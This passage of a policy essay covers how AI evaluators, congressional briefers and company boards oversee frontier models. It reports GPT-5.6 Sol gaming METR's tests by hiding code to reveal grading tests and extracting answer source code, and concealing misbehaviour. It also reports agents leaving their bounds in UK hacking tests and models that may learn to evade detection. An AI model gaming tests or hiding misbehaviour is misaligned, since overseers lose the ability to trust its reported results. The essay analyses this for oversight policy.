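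| UK AISI | Civil servants declare relevant interests and stay out of decisions that affect them. | They may need permission for a new job. The government can impose a wait or restrict lobbying, for up to two years in senior cases. |
| EU AI Office | Staff declare conflicts and withdraw from matters that could compromise their independence. | They must normally report new jobs for two years. The Commission can forbid one that conflicts with its interests. |

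The American rules mostly restrict lobbying, so a CAISI tester could examine a model in May and work for its developer in June. The rule for American bank examiners is stricter. For a year after leaving, a senior examiner may not take pay from a bank he was responsible for.

A cooling-off period of this kind removes much of the reward for leniency, but it makes the job less attractive. Suppose an evaluator earns $190,000 in government and could earn $500,000 at a developer. If she has to spend a year in another $190,000 job first, the wait costs her $310,000. If she spends two years in government, that is equivalent to a pay cut of $155,000 a year, to $35,000. If she spends six years, the cut is about $52,000 a year. Cooling-off periods therefore suit long careers but are nearly incompatible with the tours of duty that Kratsios wants.

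Officials respond to restrictions on their later employment. In the United States, these restrictions begin at a certain salary, and Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, in *Closing the Revolving Door*, found that federal salaries bunch just below it. In the agencies where the incentive to avoid the restrictions was strongest, about a third of regulators gave up roughly 5% of their potential pay to do so. Such people would also hesitate to apply for a job with a long post-employment ban.

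The ban could be limited to developers whose models the evaluator had judged in her last year or two. But there are few frontier developers, and an evaluator who had worked on models from all of them would still be unable to join any. The oversight body could assign each evaluator to one or two companies, but then she might grow too close to them. The best compromise is probably a one-year ban for those who sign adequacy judgements, with compensation for part of their lost income. Everyone else would have to report job talks immediately and withdraw from any review of the company concerned.

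Shares are a more immediate problem, because many of the best recruits have worked at a developer. Shares in a private company can be hard to sell, and the American exemption for small holdings does not cover them. An evaluator who still owned Anthropic shares would have little left to test. She would have to avoid Anthropic's models and perhaps those of its competitors, since a bad result for OpenAI could raise the value of her shares. An oversight body should require new evaluators to sell within a fixed period and give them other work until they have. The US government lets officials postpone capital gains tax when they have to sell assets to avoid a conflict of interest, which makes such a rule easier to accept.

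### AI tools in place of staff

AI tools can do some of the work that oversight bodies lack the staff for. They write test software, attack safeguards and read logs much faster than people can. UK AISI's red team already develops automated attack methods, and the July investigators used AI agents to read transcripts.

Someone still has to check the tools, which is difficult when the behaviour they are meant to detect is rare. Suppose a model reads 100,000 transcripts and reports no problems. If people then read 300 at random and also find none, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the transcripts contain a problem, which still allows for almost 1,000 bad ones. In the July investigation, between three and six of about 1,200 agents had considered alerting a human. If the number was three, a person who read 300 of the transcripts at random would have had about a 42% chance of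 missing all three.

A better check is for staff to add misconduct to 50 transcripts and see how many the tool finds. If it finds 45, its detection rate for that kind of misconduct is roughly 90%, though a capable model might recognise the planted examples and examine them more closely. Inventing realistic examples takes skilled investigators, so the tools reduce the need for log readers more than the need for these investigators.

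The most capable tools come from the developers under review. A model may miss faults in another model from the same developer that had similar training, even without any intent to deceive. The developer can also change the model between two reviews or withdraw access to it. These risks strengthen the case for using an open-weight model, or a competitor's model that the oversight body runs on its own machines.

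An oversight body could have two models from different sources read the same logs, and assign its staff to the cases where the models disagree. A person should also read a random sample of the cases where they agree, because two models trained on much the same text can miss the same thing. This would let a team of thirty cover far more than it could alone. The team would still need people with enough expertise to overrule both models, and developers pay the most to hire those people.

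## Who briefs the overseers

Testers rely on briefers to explain their findings to the people with power over a developer, and many briefers have never tested a model. The table lists the main people who brief members of the US Congress.

| Briefer | Who pays | What they know best | What they want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal staff | Congress, through the member's office budget | The member's views and voters | Success for the member |
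| Committee staff | Congress, though the chair or senior minority member hires them | The committee's laws, agencies and past hearings | Success for their side of the committee |
| Support agencies | Congress | Law, budgets, federal programmes and published research | The trust of both parties, and next year's budget |
| Fellows from outside | Usually a foundation or nonprofit, sometimes with company money | Often the technology itself | Experience, influence and a good next job |
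| Company lobbyists | The company | Its products and plans, as far as it tells them | Rules that suit the company |
| Academics | Universities and research funders, which can include companies | Research methods and evidence | Influence and money for research |
| Advocacy groups | Donors | The arguments and bills on their issue | A particular policy |
| Intelligence officers | The executive branch | Foreign programmes and secret threats | To protect their sources and their standing with the president |

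A legislator can easily take a lobbyist's interest into account because everyone knows who the lobbyist works for, but this is harder with a fellow whose salary comes from a foundation the legislator has never heard of.

### The staff of Congress

A member of the House can employ up to 18 permanent staff, who together cover every subject Congress deals with. The staffer who handles AI usually handles other subjects too. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a right-leaning think tank, told Transformer that staff come to him saying "my boss wants to do something on AI" and have no further instructions.

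Committee staff can specialise more, but their number has fallen by 33% since 1994, according to R Street Institute's *Republicans' cognitive dissonance about Congress*. A 2023 report by the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, says the House Science Committee's staff shrank by nearly 45% between 1994 and 2016. It adds that only 2% of congressional staff have a doctorate and that poor pay makes them leave quickly.

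Support agencies, the nonpartisan offices that do research for Congress, have an advantage over outside experts because staff of both parties trust their work, according to a study cited by the Brennan Center. Even the most ideological staff trusted it twice as much as material from outside groups that shared their views. But in a 2016 survey of senior staff, 81% called access to nonpartisan expertise very important and only 24% were very satisfied with what they had.

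Between 2005 and 2011, Congress spent nearly $1 billion on a "virtual fence" of sensors and cameras that Boeing built along the border. The fence did not work properly. Signs of trouble had appeared by 2007, but the Brennan Center found no indication that anyone raised them in oversight. Congress seems to have relied on Boeing, which testified that year that the fence used "proven technology". The company's account was hard for legislators to check, even though the fence was a much simpler system than a frontier model.

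### The Office of Technology Assessment

From 1972 to 1995, Congress had its own office to advise it on technology, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Its governing board had six senators and six representatives, half from each party, so neither party could outvote the other if everyone attended. Ten outside experts advised the board.

A study by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) began with a request, normally from a committee chair, who could also make one on behalf of the senior minority member. OTA's board then decided whether the office should take it on. Staff did the work with a panel of outside advisers chosen for their different interests and experience, and the board checked that the study had followed the rules before the report came out. The committee that asked for the study received the full report, and every member of Congress could read a summary. Reports usually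 set out options and left the choice to Congress.

The office produced about 750 reports in this way, typically 100 to 300 pages long, and had nearly 150 staff at its peak. Its staff also did quicker work. During the Clean Air Act debates, they used models to show two committees what different provisions would do.

Congress cut the Office of Technology Assessment's (OTA) funding to zero in 1995, when Newt Gingrich, the new Republican Speaker, wanted a smaller government. The office cost $22 million a year at the time, about $45 million in today's money. *Bring back the OTA* (Duffany, 2025) gives two explanations for the closure from Granger Morgan, an engineer who once worked there. Morgan wrote at the time that the office was small and was overlooked in the rush to downsize. He later also blamed its prominent work on President Reagan's missile defence programme, which had angered conservatives.

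The balanced board protected each study from partisan interference but could not protect the office's budget. Since committee chairs requested most of the work, ordinary members had less reason to defend the office. Daniel Schuman and Zach Graves have written a plan for a successor that would serve those members better and report faster. Speed would matter even more for AI, because a 200-page study that takes a year is useful for writing a law but would arrive far too late for a decision about a model under a thirty-day review.

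The 1972 act that created OTA is still in force, according to Liberal Currents' *Congress Needs Its Tech Experts Back*, so Congress could revive the office by funding it. The House included $6 million in a draft budget for 2020, but the Senate removed it. In May 2025, 34 House Democrats asked for the same amount. Graves thinks an equivalent office would now cost closer to $100 million a year, so $6 million would pay for little more than a start. Support for a House bill to modernise OTA has also fallen, from 51 cosponsors in 2019, one of them a Republican, to 31 in the next Congress and 11 in the one after that.

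### What Congress has now

The closest thing to a successor is the Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team at the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The team started in 2019 with 49 people and had 157 by August 2023. Transformer put it at more than 100 this year. GAO said in September 2025 that it had published nearly 40 technology assessments since 2019, along with short explainers, including a two-page one on AI agents.

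GAO can demand records from federal agencies, which makes it well suited to examining AI that the government runs, but it has no general right to a private developer's records. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, calls GAO's technology team "better than nothing" but not a replacement for OTA. Senator Charles Grassley, a Republican who sat on OTA's board, made a similar point about GAO in 1995. He said it had the habits of an auditor and that 4% of its staff had doctorates, compared with 58% at OTA. GAO has hired many scientists since then, but its technology team still has no bipartisan board to choose and check its studies.

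GAO's budget is also insecure. In 2025 the House tried to cut it nearly in half and to bar GAO from suing for the release of money the president was withholding. The attempt failed, ArcaMax reports. Gene Dodaro, who then led GAO, had warned that the cut would mean losing at least 2,200 people, or 63% of the workforce, according to MeriTalk. For fiscal 2027 GAO has asked for $860 million and plans for the equivalent of 3,210 full-time staff, 10.2% fewer than at the end of fiscal 2024. GAO has had only an acting head since December 2025, and the president nominates the next permanent head.

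The Congressional Research Service (CRS) answers questions from members of Congress and their staff, usually in confidence. It has about 596 staff and gives roughly 75,000 tailored responses a year, according to a summary of its testimony by Citizen Portal. Legis1 puts the number of policy analysts and attorneys at about 400. That averages nearly four responses a week for each of them, on top of their other work. CRS can explain the FRONTIER Act to a member within a day, but its analysts have neither the time nor the access to investigate what a model did in training.

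The Librarian of Congress appoints the director of CRS, according to Ballotpedia's *Congressional Research Service*, and the president appoints the Librarian. President Trump dismissed the Librarian, Carla Hayden, in May 2025. So the executive branch has some indirect influence over an office that helps Congress oversee it.

CRS has also tried using AI to write for Congress. FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI* (2026) reported that CRS tested six language models over two years on about 3,000 bill summaries, and that fewer than 3% met its standards. Some of those models must now be well out of date, so the current failure rate is probably lower. Companies and think tanks are also building policy analysis tools for congressional staff, according to the Committee on House Administration's *Chairman Steil Delivers Opening Remarks at Full Committee Hearing*. A staffer who asks a developer's chatbot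 to explain a bill about that developer may not realise that the company is, in effect, briefing them.

### The Tech CONNECT Act

The *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026*, a draft bill published in July, would add an office to connect these sources. It comes from the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), which Congress created to study biotechnology and national security, but it covers all science and technology, including AI. NSCEB was still seeking sponsors that month, and its *Legislative Drafts* presents the bill as a starting point for discussion. The bill has to settle most of the questions that any office of briefers would face.

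The Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate would appoint a Congressional Science and Technology Advisor. They would have to choose from three people at the Congressional Research Service and three on the Government Accountability Office's technology team, recommended by a committee in each chamber, and could not consider party. The deputy would have to come from the other agency. These rules make it hard to install a lobbyist or a party loyalist, but they also exclude anyone who has spent a career testing models elsewhere. The president pro tempore is a senior member of the Senate's majority party, so when one party controls both chambers, as the Democrats will from January, that party makes the choice alone.

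An adviser's five-year term spans at least two House elections. But the term is renewable, so an adviser who wants another one has a reason to please the leaders who will decide.

Either chamber could remove the adviser by passing a resolution, without giving a reason. A narrow House majority could dismiss someone whose assessment embarrassed the Speaker, even if every senator objected. The head of GAO is much safer, because removing him takes impeachment or an act of both chambers for specified causes. The president could not dismiss the adviser, which protects the adviser when assessing the government's own AI. The draft mistakenly tells the two leaders to carry out the paragraph on removal within 90 days, when it must mean the one on appointment.

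Any member or committee of Congress could ask the office for an assessment. This would improve on the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), because members of the minority could get an answer without a chair's help. But the office would need some way to rank requests, or 535 members could easily swamp it.

The office would hold monthly briefings for members and staff "with contributions from leaders in technology industries". A fact sheet from NSCEB describes the briefings as bipartisan, with experts from industry and academia, but only industry appears in the text of the bill. The fact sheet also says they would be off the record, which may make speakers franker but would prevent outsiders from correcting false claims. Under the bill as drafted, a nonpartisan office could end up lending its credibility to monthly presentations by companies.

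Under the draft bill, the adviser could accept unpaid staff and cover their expenses. The bill doesn't stop a developer from continuing to pay an engineer while she works in the office that briefs Congress about that developer. The office would be subject to existing laws on financial disclosure and lobbying by former staff, but these mostly cover highly paid employees. Federal agencies could also lend staff, which creates a similar conflict when Congress asks about the lending agency's use of AI.

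A committee could borrow the office's experts or get help recruiting its own. CRS used to lend experts to committees but has stopped, and the Brennan Center thinks the practice made committees better at technical work. A borrowed expert could sit beside the chair during a hearing and notice an evasive answer in time for the chair to ask a follow-up question. Committee requests usually come from the chair, so the adviser would have to make sure that the minority benefits too.

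Federal agencies, but not companies, would have to give the office any information it asked for unless a law prohibited sharing it.

The draft authorises no money, an omission critics also found in the FRONTIER Act, and does not require the office to publish anything. The clauses on choosing the adviser and hiring staff protect independence fairly well, but those on removal, industry briefings and unpaid staff undo much of that protection. These weaknesses would be easy to fix. Removing the adviser could require the agreement of both chambers and a stated cause, and the office could refuse unpaid staff who are on a company's payroll. The Brennan Center's plan for an expert hub inside GAO includes conflict-of-interest screening for outside experts, which would also suit the monthly briefings.

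A companion draft, NSCEB's *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026), would write GAO's technology team into law for ten years and give it $13.4 million a year. At GAO's average cost of about $283,000 per employee, that would pay for 47 people, less than a third of the team's 2023 size, so the money only makes sense as an addition to the team's present budget. This bill is less ambitious than its companion but probably safer, because the team already exists and both parties use it.

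### Lobbyists and company briefings

OpenAI and Anthropic together spent $6 million on lobbying in 2025, according to Transformer. Google spent $16.5 million and Meta $26 million, though much of their lobbying concerned subjects other than AI. The $48.5 million total is slightly more than OTA's last annual budget in today's money and about eight times what House Democrats requested to revive the office.

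Company briefers can tell Congress things that nobody else can, such as what a model in training can already do and when it might be released. They usually speak accurately, since a lobbyist caught in a lie loses access. But they choose the subject, and a member who has heard a good account of a company's safety tests may not think to ask about the models it never releases. Kosar wants someone who can "help legislators understand what they're not being told".

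In September 2023 Chuck Schumer opened the Senate's AI forums with a closed session that included Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang. He also invited labour and civil rights representatives. Schumer said everyone in the room agreed that government had a role in regulating AI, according to SFist's *Tech Bigwigs Zuckerberg, Musk, Altman and Others Hold Private Meeting With Congress* (2023). Agreeing to this has no consequences for a company until someone proposes a particular rule. Because the session was closed, outside experts could not challenge what the executives said about their own products.

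### Fellows and their funders

Fellowships give Congress technical people at almost no cost to the taxpayer. TechCongress places technologists in members' offices, and the Horizon Fellowship places experts in emerging technology in Congress and federal agencies. FAI's Conservative AI Policy Fellowship instead trains people who already work in Congress or the administration. FAI also co-sponsors a network for more senior policymakers, with dinners and trips to San Francisco to hear from AI companies. Hammond says technical talent is scarcest on the right.

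Critics say that too many fellowships have links to the technology industry. Politico reported in 2023 that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, IBM and Nvidia had helped to pay for AI fellows in the Senate through a scientific association. It also reported on Horizon, whose main funder was Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving). That foundation's money comes largely from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and early investor in Anthropic. The foundation has long worried about catastrophic risks from AI, and critics feared that Horizon's fellows would steer Congress towards those risks and away from present harms, and towards licensing rules that large developers could afford more easily than small ones.

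Kosar, by contrast, considers even industry-funded fellowships broadly good, especially if they persuade skilled people to stay in government. Members also choose their own fellows and can ignore their advice. But he asks why Congress relies on the private sector for "brain power" when it "can just hire it itself".

These funding links show dependence, but nobody has shown that a fellow changed a bill to please a funder. That would be hard to show because the advice is private and a fellow may sincerely hold the funder's views. A member's office could at least publish who pays each fellow and keep fellows away from bills that directly affect a funder. Kosar's remedy is better, because if Congress paid for these posts itself, it would get the same people without the conflict.

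### Seminars and boot camps

Some briefings last for days. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) invited senior congressional staff to a seminar called "The Future of AI" from 31 March to 2 April 2026. MIT faculty gave the talks, and the seminar covered travel and hotels with support from an Alfred P. Sloan Foundation grant. The House Committee on Ethics (2026) had to approve each House employee's trip in advance, and the employee had to file a disclosure within 15 days of returning. House employees don't have to file this disclosure after a two-hour briefing in a lobbyist's office.

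Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) ran from 10 to 12 August. Stanford academics taught most of its 15 sessions, on subjects from chips and robotics to health care and the law. Reducing risk, governance and AI agents got one session each. An hour on agents seems short a month after the attack on Hugging Face, though the organisers must have planned much of the programme before then.

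The industry was most prominent in the evenings. Three people spoke at one dinner: Jensen Huang of Nvidia; Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor who also runs an AI company; and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state who sits on the board of another. John Hennessy, the chairman of Google's parent company, spoke the next evening. Huang has a strong interest in the export rules that some of the staff may help to write. Universities have interests as well, and the organisers argue in their welcome letter for sustained investment in academic research. These interests do not make the teaching wrong. A seminar on how models work can help staff question a company for years afterwards, and few people outside universities have the time to teach one.

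### A briefing without the companies

Senator Bernie Sanders invited senators to a private, one-hour briefing on 16 September. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that it would be bipartisan and cover the "extraordinary dangers" of AI. The speakers were to be Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 to speak freely; Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute; and Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators of the July attack. Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, pointed out that the programme included no speaker from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta.

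The three had no product to sell, but they had known positions. Hinton puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within three decades at 10–20%, and Cotra warned of an AI takeover in 2022, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Sets Briefing on 'Extraordinary Dangers' Posed by Breakneck AI Development*. At a public panel Sanders held in April, Tegmark had called the risk of civilisational collapse from unregulated AI "a lot higher than 20%", as Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026) reported. His institute held a rally for curbs on AI the day before the briefing. Sanders spoke there and promised a bill to ban superintelligent AI, according to KPCW's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026). Senators would not have heard a serious case against the ban from these three.

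The speakers also knew different kinds of things. Cotra had read the agents' transcripts and could tell senators what had happened. A few days later, *Reporter's Notebook* (Pergram, 2026) reported Hinton's warning that Congress has a year at most to act. Hinton understands the technology deeply, but his warning is a forecast and does not rest on access to any laboratory's current models. Senators can reasonably give weight to both, but a briefer should tell them that Cotra was describing events and Hinton was making a forecast.

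Leaving out the companies avoided the usual bias, but it also excluded the people who could say what was happening inside OpenAI that week. The best format would probably have an investigator like Cotra speak first, let the company answer her in the same room, and include an expert who thinks the danger is exaggerated. Three 20-minute talks would fill an hour and leave no time for questions, so the session would need an afternoon.

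### Briefings by officials

Intelligence officers may be an oversight body's only source on foreign AI programmes and on the government's own. A recent briefing on Iran shows the difficulty of relying on them. In March Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, submitted written testimony that Iran had made no effort to rebuild its nuclear enrichment, which contradicted the president. Blake (2026) reports in *Takeaways from intelligence officials' testimony amid war with Iran* that she left that passage out when she spoke and said she was short of time. The omission came to light because the committee had the written testimony, and she confirmed the passage when a senator asked about it.

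In September a Pentagon official gave senators a legally required classified briefing on defence strategy. Republicans and Democrats complained that he had brought no statement and dodged their questions, although one Republican said the official had answered all his questions. The committee's chairman would not comment because the session was secret, according to Boston 25 News' *Senators from both parties voice criticism about Pentagon briefing*. The public could not tell who was right. Committees overseeing secret AI programmes should insist on a written statement before each briefing and bring their own cleared staff to compare it with earlier statements.

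### The German office

Unlike the United States, Germany has kept its parliamentary technology assessment office, the Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag (TAB), which dates from 1990. A research institute in Karlsruhe runs it under contract, so its staff work for neither the parties nor a ministry. Members from each party group on the research committee prepare the choice of topics, normally by agreement, and the committee decides. Transformer reports that Germany was one of the first countries to publish a parliamentary study of generative AI, within six months of ChatGPT's launch.

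Seeking agreement gives opposition parties a share in every study, which makes the results harder to dismiss, but it can also keep divisive subjects off the list. The contract comes up for renewal every few years, so the institute depends on parliament's goodwill, though that is better for a legislature's briefers than depending on an industry. Germany's example shows that such an office can produce an overview quickly, but not that TAB could judge a particular frontier model, which would require the access discussed earlier.

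### Agency heads and company directors

An agency head has far more staff than a legislator, and they brief her every day, but they may have little information except the developer's account. A Secretary of Commerce weighing an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would need a staff member who had seen the logs, or at least a licensed verifier's full report.

Directors are in a weaker position because their safety briefings come mostly from management. A company's board committee on safety hears from the chief executive, the heads of research and safety, and the company's lawyers. OpenAI wrote in September 2024 that company leadership would brief its Safety and Security Committee on the safety evaluations for major releases. The company had also retained former security officials to advise the committee in its early months. All of these people depended for their jobs or fees on the company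 whose release the directors might have to stop.

Reports from outside evaluators and auditors should improve on that. But a director who has another job and receives a long technical report the week before a launch will probably ask management to explain it.

American company law already deals with this problem in accounting. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the outside auditor of a listed company reports directly to the board's audit committee, which can hire its own advisers and make the company pay for them. A safety committee with the same right could employ two or three technical staff to read the evaluators' full reports before each meeting and question the researchers who ran the tests. The company would still pay these staff, but the committee would hire and dismiss them.

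## How a briefing changes what overseers believe

Technical staff who read every evaluator's report for a board still have to condense hundreds of pages into two or three. How they do this can change the board's decision, even if every sentence they write is true.

### Seven choices in a brief

Suppose a company's safety committee will decide whether to release a model, and a briefer preparing the paper for the meeting first needs to know what question to answer. A model can pass all of its developer's tests while the logs of its internal use contain a serious incident. If the committee has asked only whether the model passed, the briefer can correctly answer yes, and the directors may approve the release without hearing of the incident. Management often drafts the agenda, so it may have chosen the question before the briefer starts writing.

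Then the briefer picks his sources. The developer's own report is usually the easiest to get and the clearest. He might add a consultant's memo and a newspaper article, but if the consultant and the journalist both worked from the developer's report, the three sources will look independent to the directors even though they all rely on that report.

A briefer has a lot of freedom in choosing which result to present first, and most directors will remember whichever one they hear first. In UK AISI's hacking tests in July, agents went out of bounds in 8% of all runs, 21% of runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5, and 3% of runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The briefer could accurately lead with any of these figures, or with the fact that AISI has found no resulting harm.

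A briefing can mislead by omitting caveats or by applying them unevenly. If the briefer attaches four qualifications to each alarming result and none to the reassuring ones, readers will discount the alarming results, even though every qualification is true. The phrase "no evidence of deception" is especially misleading because it is equally true after a thorough search and after no search at all.

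The options listed at the end of a briefing limit what the directors think they can do. If they have to choose between releasing the model now and delaying it six months, they will probably release it. They might choose differently if the briefer added a third option, such as releasing it to a few customers while engineers repair a fault.

A late briefing can also leave overseers with fewer options. In a thirty-day review, overseers who hear of a problem on day 5 can order more tests. If they hear of it on day 28, they must either approve a model they don't understand or stop a launch that the company has already announced.

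Someone also decides who receives the brief. If only the chair sees the details, the other directors cannot question them, and the company can later say truthfully that it informed the committee. Such a limit may be justified, for example to protect a security secret, but it can also exclude the only person who would have noticed a mistake.

### Three accurate briefs about one model

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how much accurate briefs can differ. METR measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was hard to measure because the model cheated. In some tasks it hid code in its submissions to reveal the tests used to grade it, and in another it extracted the source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of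 cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same software.

The result depends on what one does with those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, the standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None published |

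A briefer with room for one sentence could write any of these:

1. "On METR's standard scoring, GPT-5.6 Sol has a time horizon of about 11 hours, roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6."
2. "When METR gave credit for every task the model completed by any means, its estimate exceeded 270 hours, nearly seven weeks of full-time work."
3. "When METR left out the attempts in which the model cheated, the plausible range ran from 13 hours to more than five years of full-time work."

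The first brief suggests releasing the model on schedule, since a competitor already offers something similar. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* made the same comparison, but added that the model was less impressive than Claude Mythos. The second brief suggests a halt, and the third suggests postponing the decision until there is a better test.

The first brief omits the cheating. The second omits that METR's tasks cannot reliably measure a horizon anywhere near that long, and the third that METR reached a conclusion anyway. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend in AI and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. An overseer could rely on a brief like this:

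METR could not reliably measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. Its estimates range from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how it counts the model's frequent cheating. Based on OpenAI's other test scores and the general trend, METR believes the model is not significantly beyond the best existing systems and could not fully automate AI research. The cheating is itself a finding, and the model also concealed misbehaviour. OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, but METR says it did not change any conclusions in response to OpenAI's review.

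This takes about 100 words, so it still fits at the top of a page. It shows directors that the case for release depends on METR's judgement and that part of the evidence came from OpenAI. They could then ask to see the test scores.

A briefer could also misread results from the next model. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported such open misbehaviour, because this suggested the company would also catch something worse. If a later model misbehaves much less, METR may become more worried, since the model might have learned to avoid detection. A 90% fall in misbehaviour could therefore be good news or very bad news, and METR says a traditional test before release cannot show which.

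### The Crawford–Sobel model

A briefer who wants a particular decision may still share some of what he knows. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much he will share, using a model economists usually call the Crawford–Sobel model.

In a simple version, the briefer knows a risk m, which lies between 0 and 1. The overseer knows only that every value is equally likely. He sends her a message, which costs him nothing and which she cannot check, and she then settles on an estimate y. Their losses are

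overseer: (y − m)²

briefer: (y − (m − b))²

The overseer wants her estimate to match the true risk, while the briefer wants it to be lower than the true risk by b. Because the losses are quadratic, doubling an error quadruples the loss.

The briefer cannot credibly report an exact figure. Suppose the true risk is 0.60 and he wants the overseer's estimate to be 0.05 lower (b = 0.05). If she believed whatever number she heard, he would say 0.55. Since she knows his bias, she would add 0.05 to his figure, so he would say 0.50 instead, and she would have to add still more. Broad categories can still be credible, because calling a medium risk "low" would often lower her estimate by more than he wants.

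In an equilibrium, neither of them gains by changing how they send or read messages. With b = 0.05, the most informative equilibrium has three messages:

| Message | True risk | Overseer's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 to 0.53 | 0.27 |
| Medium | 0.53 to 0.87 | 0.70 |
| High | 0.87 to 1 | 0.93 |

When the risk is about 0.53, the briefer wants the overseer's estimate to be 0.48. That is equally far from 0.27, her estimate if he says "low", and 0.70, her estimate if he says "medium", so he is indifferent between the two. The boundary between "low" and "medium" is therefore at about 0.53. "Low" covers more than half the range, so an overseer who hears it cannot tell a risk of 0.05 from one of 0.50.

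An equilibrium with N messages exists only if

2N(N − 1)b < 1

With b = 0.05, the left side is 0.6 for three messages and 1.2 for four, so at most three messages are possible. Once b reaches about 0.083, the maximum falls to two. When b is 0.25 or higher, the briefing gives the overseer no information.

A slightly biased briefer is still very useful. With b = 0.05, his three messages reduce the overseer's average squared error by about 81% compared with no briefing. They also don't lower her estimates on average, because she allows for his bias. She does lose precision, mostly at the low end of the scale, where a briefer who wants a release would put most models.

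The model leaves out a good deal. It has only one briefer, and nobody ever checks what he says. It also assumes that the overseer knows how biased he is. If she thinks he is neutral, he can lower her estimate just by naming a lower number.

The briefer in the model also faces no penalty for lying, whereas a real briefer who invents a test result could lose his job. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts this approach with an older one, by Grossman and Milgrom, in which people can withhold information but cannot lie. A sceptical overseer can do well in that setting by treating every missing result as bad news, which gives the briefer a reason to disclose all but the worst. But she has to know which results exist, so it would help her to have a list of the planned tests before anyone runs them.

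### Briefing experiments in a state legislature

In *Legislating while Learning*, Zelizer (2018) tested whether briefings change what legislators do. His first experiment covered 76 members of the lower house of an unnamed American state and 16 bills about military veterans. A staffer for the house's veterans' caucus met members one at a time and explained four of the bills, chosen at random for each member. Members cosponsored 13.5% of the bills they had been briefed on and 8.1% of those they had not.

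The meetings probably did more than advertise the bills, because the increase was about as large for bills that reached the floor, which every member would have heard of. The meetings mainly influenced members who already tended to support the same sponsor's bills, so better information somewhat sharpened the existing divisions.

One of the 16 bills contained a serious drafting error, which its sponsor corrected after the briefings. Among members who were not briefed on the bill, 93% voted for the corrected version. Support was about 17 percentage points lower among those who were briefed. This is weak evidence because Zelizer picked out the bill after the fact, but it suggests that a briefing can also make legislators more cautious.

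A sample one-page handout describes a problem, a solution and the cost, but gives no alternative solution or argument against the bill. Such a page can favour the sponsor even if everything on it is accurate.

Zelizer repeated the experiment the next year and used both rounds to see whether the effect of a briefing spread between members who shared an office. A member's own briefing raised cosponsorship by 4.5 percentage points. If only an officemate had a briefing, cosponsorship rose by 3.5 points, and if both did, it rose by 11.8. The officemate effect appeared only for bills that reached the floor, where members had to take a position. Zelizer (2019), in *When one state legislator changes their position, expect others to follow*, concludes that legislators depend on one another when they decide. A mistake in a brief could presumably spread in the same way.

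In the second round, a citizen who campaigned for veterans gave the same information to a separate random group of members. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports a cosponsorship rate of 26.7% when members were assigned to the staffer, 13.5% when they were assigned to the campaigner and 16.3% when they were assigned to neither. Much of the staffer's lead came from chance differences in which bills each group discussed, and adjusting for these reduced his effect to about four percentage points. In three more experiments, professional lobbyists for colleges sent research to legislators in a northern state and asked them to post support on Twitter, with no detectable effect.

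The comparison involved only one staffer and one campaigner, so their personalities may explain part of the difference. But if legislators are more cautious about information from lobbyists than from staff, a developer may gain more by shaping what staff believe than by meeting the legislators. Nobody has run such an experiment on AI oversight. Helping veterans is popular, and the legislature in the first two experiments had few staff, so the effect on a contested AI bill in Congress could be much smaller.

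### Staff who are sincerely wrong

A briefer can pass on a mistake without meaning to steer anyone. For *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*, Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes (2018) surveyed the top policy staff in congressional offices in August 2016. They asked staff what share of the member's constituents supported each of five policies, and compared the answers with estimates from large opinion surveys.

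Among the staff, 91% underestimated constituents' support for background checks on gun sales, and 78% underestimated support for limits on carbon dioxide emissions. On the carbon question, about 72% were off by more than seven percentage points, which is roughly the uncertainty in the estimates of actual support. Every Democratic staffer underestimated support for repealing President Obama's health care law, and nearly every Republican staffer overestimated it. More than 80% of the staff had said that constituents' opinions or messages were very or extremely important to the advice they gave.

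Staff who relied more on business and conservative groups for information had a more distorted picture of what their constituents wanted. This is only a correlation, but an experiment within the survey supports it. Staff were more likely to treat letters from businesses as representative of their constituents than letters from ordinary people. In another experiment, staff said only how many statements on a list applied to them, so nobody had to admit to a particular one. From these counts, Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues estimate that about 45% had changed their opinion of a bill after a group donated to their member's campaign.

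Only 101 people answered the survey, a response rate of 9.6%, and Democratic offices were overrepresented. The survey also concerned public opinion, which is easier to measure than the risk from an AI model. The likely parallel is a staffer who hears from developers every week and almost never from an independent tester. He may sincerely come to think that the developers' view of a risk is the normal one, so asking him to be honest will not correct it.

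### The CIA's briefings on interrogation

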